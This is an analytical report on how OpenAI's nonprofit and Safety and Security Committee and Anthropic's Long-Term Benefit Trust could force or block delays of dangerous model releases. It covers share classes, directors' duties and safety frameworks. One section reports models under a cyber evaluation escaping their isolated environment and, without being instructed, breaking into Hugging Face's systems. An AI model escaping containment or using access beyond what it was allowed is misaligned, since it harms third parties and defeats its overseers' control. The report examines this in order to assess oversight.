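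Delaware judges usually give companies wide freedom over charter terms. In *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), for example, the state's supreme court upheld charter clauses that sent certain securities lawsuits to federal court. Not For Private Gain also assumed that a charter could change the default duty. In a May 2025 letter, it warned that the PBC's directors would not have to put the mission first unless the charter modified their obligations.

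OpenAI's reading fits the wording of section 365(a), which refers to managing the company's business and affairs, and it works well for a 90-day delay that costs less than 1% of the company's value. It would be harder to defend if one safety decision put most of that value at risk. If the board permanently withdrew all the company's models, shareholders could fairly say that nobody had weighed their interests against the other considerations.

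If a court struck down the clause, OpenAI's directors could still choose the delay, because section 365(b) would protect that decision. The SSC would also have a strong argument that its veto survived. Its members act as directors of the nonprofit, to which section 365 does not apply, and their approval right comes from a contract. But the PBC's directors would no longer have to ignore the $4 billion, and some of them might vote to release the model despite a 0.2% risk.

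The uncertainty makes it harder for the board to keep records that protect its directors. Minutes showing that the directors weighed shareholders' losses would protect them at an ordinary PBC, but at OpenAI the same minutes would be evidence that they had broken the mission-only rule.

The attorneys general made the clause a condition of not opposing the restructuring, and Jennings hired independent counsel for her review. Their acceptance does not bind a court, or shareholders who did not sign the agreements. But both offices would have good reason to defend the clause. If a judge struck it down, they could argue that OpenAI no longer met the terms on which they had allowed the restructuring.

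### The committee's record and the Hugging Face incident

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of these delays, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them cost the company much money.

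In July 2026 OpenAI had a serious safety failure that did not involve a release. On July 21 it disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability fully, and that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

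Employees had several chances to intervene. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the AI agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI did not realize that its own models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

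OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the SSC about the early warnings. The committee's mandate covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded a halt to the tests if it had known about the danger. A committee that first examines a model closely shortly before release would be too late to prevent this kind of accident. OpenAI says the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

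Not For Private Gain rates the company as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of the incident. The evidence for a breach is weak so far, because the rule applies to the PBC's directors and the SSC, while employees made the known mistakes. People can also underestimate a danger without weighing it against profit. The stronger criticism is that the directors may not have had a reliable way to learn what employees knew.

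The California attorney general's office is investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards.

OpenAI slowed some of its work after the incident. By August it had concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have a critical level of hacking ability. On August 18 it announced that it required its strictest security safeguards for work on Astra, and that a significant number of training and evaluation jobs would remain paused until they met that standard. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

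On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public.

The slowdown is consistent with the mission-only rule, but it does not show that the rule changed anyone's decision. A company whose models have just broken into another business can expect investigations, legal claims and lost customers, so the directors of an ordinary corporation could have justified the same slowdown as good for shareholders.

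### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

OpenAI has published two documents on how it handles dangerous capabilities. The Preparedness Framework, whose current version dates from April 2025, is its main policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 the company added the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the newer one weaker.

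| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Judging thresholds and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group is responsible | No such assignment |
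| Models that only OpenAI's staff use | Covered | Mostly not covered |

SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, but the company wrote a separate document for the statute, the Frontier Governance Framework, so the stricter promises in its Preparedness Framework may not be covered by the law. If the board released a model that satisfied the Frontier Governance Framework but not the Preparedness Framework, the directors would have a good argument that they had not violated SB 53.

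The nonprofit could still hold the company to the stricter policy, because the SSC can demand precautions beyond any framework. If the SSC does not insist on the stricter policy, outsiders have no obvious way to enforce the Preparedness Framework, although an attorney general might cite a deliberate breach as evidence that the directors neglected the mission.

The Preparedness Framework was also incomplete, because it did not specify safeguards for a model with critical capabilities. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before OpenAI had done so. Not For Private Gain argued that the company was therefore improvising its precautions. OpenAI had announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework.

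A watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had violated California's law. OpenAI disputed the claim.

### How independent the nonprofit is

The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI one year to have a second nonprofit director, besides the SSC's chair, who does not sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks early, on September 9, 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

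Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He presented the figures as rough personal beliefs, and they do not refer to any particular model. But if delaying one model by 90 days removed a twentieth of the one-year risk, the reduction would be 0.2 percentage points, as in the example. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining the board.

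Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on the PBC's board as well. They must consider only the mission when acting for the nonprofit, but must also balance other interests when acting for the PBC, except on safety and security. The agreements require them to have annual training on the difference. If most of them are loyal mainly to the business, the nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's directors would be little use, because they would have to dismiss themselves.

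Some directors also have business ties to the company. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer. The agreements require a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent but let the PBC's board decide which outside interests compromise a director's judgment.

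The coalition also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The OpenAI Foundation describes its own role more broadly, saying the SSC governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The SSC can have that authority and still lack the staff to use it well, since its members are part-time directors.

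The committee therefore depends heavily on what OpenAI's employees tell it, and two disputes in 2026 concerned those employees. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI said that the team still existed.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the SSC. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press and argued that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The letter gives their side of a personnel dispute. If they are right about the effect on colleagues, the SSC may hear about fewer problems, which is a good reason to treat such dismissals as a safety issue.

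Outside experts may also inform the committee. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems.

The PBC must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, which implies a first report by late October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by September, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain what counts as a safety decision, when the SSC had delayed models and what resources the committee has. The agreements do not require those details.

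### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported in July that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY had joined OpenAI's boards as the company considered a listing. Both serve on the nonprofit's board as well as the PBC's.

A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because its power to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares, not from how much of the company it owns. The PBC generally needs the nonprofit's written approval to create other shares that can vote on directors. But new shares would reduce the nonprofit's 26% stake and make it easier for other investors to remove directors. If the stake fell to 15%, they would need about 78% of the shares the nonprofit doesn't own to reach a two-thirds vote, compared with 90% when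 the stake is 26%.

The nonprofit's board could also give up control voluntarily, because the memorandum lets the board decide whether to surrender the Class N shares. The attorneys general are entitled to notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, but the memorandum does not give them a veto. To block a surrender, they would have to persuade a court that it breached the directors' duty to the mission.

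Going public would probably require OpenAI to disclose more about its governance, including any contract with the SSC that matters to investors. It would also make balancing suits easier to bring, as it did at Anthropic. The minimum stake needed to sue would fall from 2% of OpenAI's stock, worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, to $2 million. An investor who lost money because of a safety delay could then ask a Delaware court whether OpenAI's charter may require directors to ignore that loss.

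## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, but it cannot order the chief executive to hold back a model. To force a 90-day delay, the trustees would have to persuade or replace enough directors to win a board vote, and Anthropic's employees may be able to block one of the replacements. The trustees' own approval matters directly in only one situation, defined in the company's safety policy.

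### A shareholder with no money at stake

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it described the LTBT as a purpose trust under Delaware common law with the same purpose as the company. In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee misuses it. A purpose trust has a stated aim and no beneficiaries, so the agreement that creates it has to say who can take the trustees to court.

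Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors could lawfully weigh the public's interests against shareholders' financial returns. The company thought this was not enough, because being a PBC gave directors no incentive to do so. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and many companies pay their directors partly in shares. The general public also cannot negotiate terms with a company, as customers and suppliers can. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", whose votes would make directors answerable for the public benefit as well.

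Anthropic issued the trust a new class of stock, Class T, when its Series C funding round closed. The number of directors the trust could elect was to rise with time and with the money Anthropic raised, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic wanted a gradual start partly so it could correct mistakes, and partly because it thought young companies work best with simple governance. In the same round, it gave investors a board seat. The trust also gained the right to be notified of actions that could significantly change the company.

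### Five classes of shares

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. Anthropic left that right in place when it went public in November, and gave its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on almost everything else.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote a share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
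| F | One share, held by the founders' company | General matters, 50.1% | No |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders are chief executive Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. They vote the Class F share through a limited liability company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that new share sales cannot dilute the Class F share, and that if most of the founders cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together the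 seven own roughly a tenth of the company, so, like Zuckerberg, they hold a much larger share of the votes than of the stock.

The Class F share disappears once the limited liability company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. The Class A holders would then decide general matters. The board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Outside investors could eventually win the three seats that the founders' votes now decide, but only as those directors' terms end. The Class T share has no expiry date.

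| Seats | Who elects the directors | Directors in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Three | All general votes, of which the founders hold 50.1% | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi |

Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was a White House official in Donald Trump's first term, and Narasimhan runs the drug maker Novartis. Razavi is a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected Razavi to the investors' seat, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The general vote now fills that seat, so the founders can choose who holds it.

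The trust's control of its fourth seat is weaker than the table suggests. The charter treats one of the four Class T directors differently from the others. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, explains that when the trust elects that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of employees. In a dispute, then, the trust and the founders can each count on choosing three directors, and the choice of the seventh may depend on Anthropic's employees.

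Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but exempts companies that a single shareholder or group controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's power therefore allows a founder to help decide whether to challenge the trust's choice of directors.

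### The trustees

The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the offering. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. A $4 billion delay would not cost the trustees any money, since they own no Anthropic stock and have no share in its profits, as Anthropic stressed when it announced Bernanke's appointment.

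Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit. Investors therefore cannot vote out a trustee who presses for an expensive delay, but the other trustees can decline to renew the term if they find the demand unreasonable.

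Only Shah remains of the original five trustees. Another, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined the trust, but by late October he was no longer a trustee. This turnover matters because a trustee needs time to learn which managers to believe about a model's dangers.

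Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trust's independence.

### Whether the trust can stop a company decision

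Press accounts disagree about the trust's power over company decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can stop them. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reported that the registration statement expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

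The company's filings support the narrower account of the trust's power. According to the registration statement Anthropic filed in October, the Class T share carries the power to elect and remove the Class T directors, but no vote on matters put to shareholders generally. Model releases are not put to shareholders, so even general voting rights would not let the trust vote on them.

The trust can stop some attempts to weaken it. The charter in force in early October required the trust's consent before the company could convert Class T stock into ordinary shares. Section 242 of Delaware's corporation statute also gives any class of shares a separate vote on a charter amendment that would worsen its rights. These powers protect the trust's position on the board, but they would not help a trustee who learned that a dangerous model was due for release within days.

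The trustees also cannot tell the directors they elect how to vote. A Class T director owes the same duties as every other director, including the balancing duty of a PBC. A director who gives outsiders' losses little weight can therefore vote to release the example model at a 0.2% risk, even if every trustee wants to wait. A director who voted for the delay only because the trustees asked would fail to exercise independent judgment.

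The trustees can respond by removing the director, so a director who wants to keep the seat will take their views seriously. But the threat of removal works best on directors who expect to face many decisions, and it is weaker when a director cares more about a single release than about the seat. The trust therefore has its main influence earlier, when it chooses directors who already give those losses a lot of weight.

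### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic publishes its rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), which described the policy in October, the company sets out its assessment of the danger in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether that assessment is adequate and on the plans for development or release that follow from it.

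The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' AI will create anyway. This is the trust's one direct say over a model. It gives the trustees more power than the original 2023 policy did, under which the board had to consult the trust before changing the policy but did not need its agreement.

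Suppose the chief executive accepts that releasing the example model now carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, but believes that rivals' models would create 0.18 percentage points of that risk even without the release. The release then adds only 0.02 points, or $2 billion of expected harm, so a delay costing $4 billion looks wasteful even to someone who cares about everyone equally. Because that argument depends on what rivals are doing, the trustees could refuse to approve the report.

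If the chief executive instead decides that the model's own safeguards have reduced the risk to 0.02%, the expected harm from releasing it is again $2 billion, but the policy leaves the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Whether the trustees get a vote therefore depends on the argument for the release as well as on the danger, and the people who want to release the model write that argument. Sharma made the related point that investors should ask who ensures the company gets the required approvals before proceeding, and what happens when management, the board and the trust disagree.

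The board can still overrule the chief executive, because it has authority over the whole business. The trust elected both Narasimhan and Liddell, who were the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October. The committee helps oversee the safety and security of models, whereas OpenAI's SSC has an explicit power to halt a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such questions.

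The legal force of the policy's approval rule depends on whether the rule is part of the safety framework that California requires Anthropic to publish and follow. If it is, a chief executive who knowingly skipped the trust's approval would be breaking state law. If the rule appears only in a voluntary policy, the board can waive it.

### If the chief executive wants to wait and investors object

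Dario Amodei is in a strong position to order the 90-day delay. The policy requires the trust's approval for some decisions to go ahead with a model, but not for a decision to delay one. Amodei would still be wise to ask for a board vote, because section 365(b) may not protect an officer who acts alone.

Investors would have less to complain about than in the standard example. Reuters reported that Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that value, a 0.2% risk of losing the whole company costs shareholders $3 billion on average, so a $4 billion delay that removes the risk leaves them $1 billion worse off. The delay would break even at a risk of about 0.27%.

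Shareholders who objected could not force a release by voting. Class A shareholders cannot outvote the founders on the three general board seats and have no vote on the other four. Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, all of it in non-voting Class N shares. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public and also received Class N shares.

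If four of the seven founders could not agree on how to vote, the Class F share would follow the Class A votes, and public shareholders could decide all three general seats. That would still leave them one seat short of a majority, and an election would probably come long after the 90 days had passed.

The objectors could also sell their shares, or sue under the balancing duty if they met section 367's minimum holding, but a court would almost certainly not interfere with a carefully considered delay. Business partners have somewhat more influence because some of Anthropic's funding depends on revenue. But the company would not run out of cash quickly. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the 12 months after September 30, according to Zinner.

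The directors are the ones who could end the delay. Dismissing the chief executive takes four votes when all seven seats are filled. If Daniela Amodei and Razavi supported him, all of the trust's directors would have to vote against him. They might do so if, for example, they thought waiting would hand the lead to a more reckless developer, but they have no investors to please. Amodei's job is therefore safer than that of Microsoft's chief executive, who answers to a board elected by outside shareholders, but less safe than Musk's, because SpaceX's board cannot dismiss him.

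### If the trust wants to wait and the chief executive refuses

The trustees would first make their request to Amodei and the directors, whom they can advise at any time. If four trustees announced that they considered a model unsafe, they would embarrass a company that markets itself on safety. But if Amodei refused, the trustees would have to work through the board, and their success would depend on how many seats they could fill in time.

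| Step | Who could prevent it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to approve the Risk Report | Nobody, but the step is available only if the case for release relies on comparison with rivals | A day |
| Win a board vote to wait | Any four of seven directors | Days |
| Replace an ordinary Class T director | Nobody | Days, once a candidate is ready |
| Replace the designated director without alleging misconduct | The nominating committee and then the employees | Weeks |
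| Dismiss the chief executive by board vote | Any four of seven directors | Days |

These times are estimates. A shareholder who holds an entire class of stock does not need to wait for an annual meeting, because Delaware lets shareholders act by written consent unless the charter forbids it. Finding the right people takes longer, because a candidate would have to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies at a few days' notice, study the evidence about the model and be willing to overrule or dismiss the company's founder.

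In late October, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, so the trust had no majority. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, according to loops. Even without that rule, an evenly divided board cannot pass a motion, so the chief executive's decision would stand. A vacancy in one of the trust's board seats therefore helps the chief executive.

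If the vacant seat were an ordinary one, the trustees could fill it themselves and have four votes. If it were the designated seat, the nominating committee could send the choice to the employees. The same would happen if all four directors were in office and the designated one sided with Amodei. The trustees could remove that director without a vote only by alleging misconduct, which does not include an honest disagreement about risk.

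Employees might well back the chief executive, as most of OpenAI's staff backed Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic's staff in effect have a formal say over one director, and they can also threaten to resign. In a vote over a 90-day delay, loyalty to the founders and whether they believed the evidence of danger would probably matter more to them than money. A $4 billion loss is about 0.27% of a $1.5 trillion company, so an employee with $5 million of stock would lose about $13,000. Some employees joined Anthropic because they worry about catastrophic risk, and the people who tested the model would be among the voters.

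Amodei could release the model before any of this was over. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, so a new board could still withdraw it. If the trustees needed 30 days to change the board, and the danger built up evenly over the 90 days that testing would have taken, withdrawing the model on day 30 would avoid two-thirds of the expected loss. At a 0.2% risk, that is about $13 billion of the $20 billion. Withdrawal would avoid much less if the main danger were theft of the model in its first week.

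A shareholder might then sue the trust. Because the trust elects most of the directors, a court would probably treat it as a controlling shareholder and apply the *Sears Hometown* limits on voting in ways that knowingly harm minority shareholders. The trustees would be removing directors to impose a delay they expected to cost shareholders money. They could answer that every investor bought shares in a PBC whose charter and prospectus described the trust and its purpose. That is a good answer, but section 365(b) protects directors' balancing decisions and does not mention shareholders, so it is unclear how far the trust could rely on that section.

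### Who can enforce or change the trust

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue for it, so the trust agreement specifies who can enforce its terms. According to Sharma, they are the voting trustees, Anthropic, the founders' limited liability company, and outside shareholders with enough votes. These shareholders, alone or as a group, must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power continuously for a year, and must keep at least that much until the lawsuit ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own.

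Few investors could ever qualify. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the company's stock, and those shares carry no votes. If the remaining two-thirds all counted, 10% of it would be worth about $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A suit over the balancing duty requires only $2 million of stock. Anyone who bought shares in the offering would also have to wait until November 2027 to qualify.

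The threshold keeps short-term investors from tying up the trustees in court whenever the trustees favor caution, but it also leaves hardly anyone outside the company able to act if the trustees do too little. If the trustees left a board seat empty for two years to avoid upsetting the founders, neither the founders nor the managers who decide when Anthropic goes to court would have a reason to sue. A group of investors with $100 billion at stake would be more likely to want a weaker trust than a more active one.

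The rules for changing the trust are meant to stop anyone from dismantling it when it becomes inconvenient, while still allowing mistakes in its design to be fixed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original rules. The trustees could amend the terms together with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also amend them without the trustees, and the required supermajority was to grow over time.

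The lawyers called the last of these a failsafe that protects shareholders against the trustees. The 2026 share structure makes outside investors less of a threat to the trust. They hold at most 49.9% of the general votes, so they cannot reach a simple majority without the founders in any count that includes the Class F share. They would regain their influence if a count excluded that share, as the enforcement threshold does. Stokel-Walker reported that any change to the structure now needs substantial agreement among several parties.

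The filing also provides for the Class T share passing from the trust to another holder. Anthropic says it planned for such events to allow "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The new holder would choose directors and might have no commitment to the mission, but those directors would still have the balancing duty and have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit.

### Is the trust powerless?

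In 2024 critics on AI safety forums argued that the trust might have no real power. Anthropic had disclosed that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but not the percentage required, the text of the trust agreement, or who was currently on the board and the trust. The critics reasoned that if a few large investors could abolish the trust at will, the trustees might never dare to use their powers, so the investors would never need to abolish it. They also suspected that Anthropic kept the terms private because the details would look bad.

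Anthropic's 2026 disclosures address much of the criticism of the trust. The company filed the trust agreement and its new charter with its registration statement, so anyone can now see who may enforce the trust and which directors it elects. It also named its directors and trustees. The trust obtained the right to elect a majority of the board within the four years Anthropic had promised, and it has used its powers, for example by appointing Narasimhan in April 2026. Google and Amazon, the investors who most worried critics, have no general voting rights.

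The documents also suggest that the founders limit the trust's power. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as the Class F share lasts, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The rules for the designated director support this reading. The founders' votes decide three board seats. The trust chooses a director for a fourth, but a committee that includes a founder can contest the choice, and employees who mostly owe their jobs to the founders then decide whether to accept it. The trust can still stop the founders from filling a majority of the board with their own candidates, because the founders cannot elect a Class T director themselves, even if employees reject the trust's choice.

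Anthropic's structure works well if investors press for a release and the founders resist, because the founders and the trust together elect every director. It works much less well if the founders themselves want to move too fast. Anthropic defends the founders' voting power by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That defense depends on trusting the founders, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust exists for cases in which trusting a company's leaders is not enough.

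Mowshowitz's other criticism is that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The original trustees included Christiano, an alignment researcher. The four in office at the time of the offering have backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics, although the prospectus lists AI safety among the areas of expertise the trust should have. In the 90-day example, the decision depends on whether *p* is nearer 0.02% or 0.2%. Trustees who cannot judge that for themselves must rely on the company's staff, including people who report to the chief executive they may need to oppose. Stubbs, a physicist who advises the government on national security, can test an argument about risk, but one trustee is not a majority. The vacancy gives the trust a chance to appoint somebody who has worked directly on AI safety.

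Other critics worry about trustees with too much power. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it accepted an independent board whose political stands later led seven American states to sell almost $1 billion of pension-fund investments. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the arrangement was ill-considered because the board's members could damage Unilever as much as they liked and nobody could easily remove them. Anthropic's trustees likewise have no money at stake, and they choose their own successors. The check on the designated director and the provisions for amending the trust are partly a response to this danger. Each such protection also makes it harder for the trustees to insist on a delay that the company does not want.

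Frazier (2026) interviewed Roberto Tallarita about the filing in November for *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Tallarita had argued in 2023 that the profit motive would be hard to contain even under structures like Anthropic's. The trust removes that motive from four or five people, but it remains for the executives and employees who own stock, and for a company that has to pay for its computers. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their personal interest in a quick release. At the offer price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. A delay that cost the company $4 billion would cost each founder about $53 million, of which about $11 million would fall on the shares they intend to keep.

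In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others. Its outside lawyers also called it an experiment. Anthropic expected the trustees to concern themselves with rare, extreme events rather than everyday decisions. For such events, they could make sure that the company's leaders had reasons to study a model's dangers before trying to be first to market. To prepare for such an event, Sharma proposed that a board have its finance chief work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay before it approves a launch. The board would also decide in advance who can order a pause and who can override it. The directors the trust elects could ask for these steps now, without replacing anyone.

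## What AI companies have given up for safety, and whether anyone sued

AI companies have turned away customers and restricted powerful models for safety or principle. The known losses are small compared with the companies' value, and no shareholder appears to have sued over them. Leaders who explain why their companies do not slow down alone mostly blame competition, not a duty to shareholders. Slowing down together could solve that problem, but it might break antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors.

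### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

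Dario Amodei refused to drop the two limits. In February 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. They designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from Pentagon systems.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California held that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other, two to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter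 Claude to stop it from doing national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The cases are about what a government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, so neither court had to decide whether Amodei was free to turn the Pentagon down. A chief executive's fiduciary freedom to refuse does not protect the company from the government's response.

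The contract was worth about four days of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The designation may have cost Anthropic more than the lost contract, because it also affects defense contractors that might have used Claude. But even a $2 billion loss would have been about 0.2% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May.

The refusal may also have helped the business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. A company that competes for scarce researchers can benefit from refusing a customer on principle, even if it loses that customer. Directors of an ordinary corporation could have defended the same refusal on that ground under the business judgment rule.

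Investors who bought shares in November knew about the dispute. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists the dispute among the risks to the business, along with damage to Amodei's reputation and the chance that AI endangers humanity's existence. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because Anthropic is a PBC, but the company still sold about $94 billion of shares.

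### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not offer it to the general public. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important systems before attackers had similar tools. Under Anthropic's policy, Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make such decisions.

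In June Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that these developers might release them with weaker safeguards. If that forecast was right, a 90-day restriction would have given defenders a head start, but a two-year restriction would have added little after the first year because attackers could have used a rival's model.

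A model can still be dangerous when a company withholds it from the public. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told Axios that a company's staff could misuse an unreleased model, or the model could leak to adversaries (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026).

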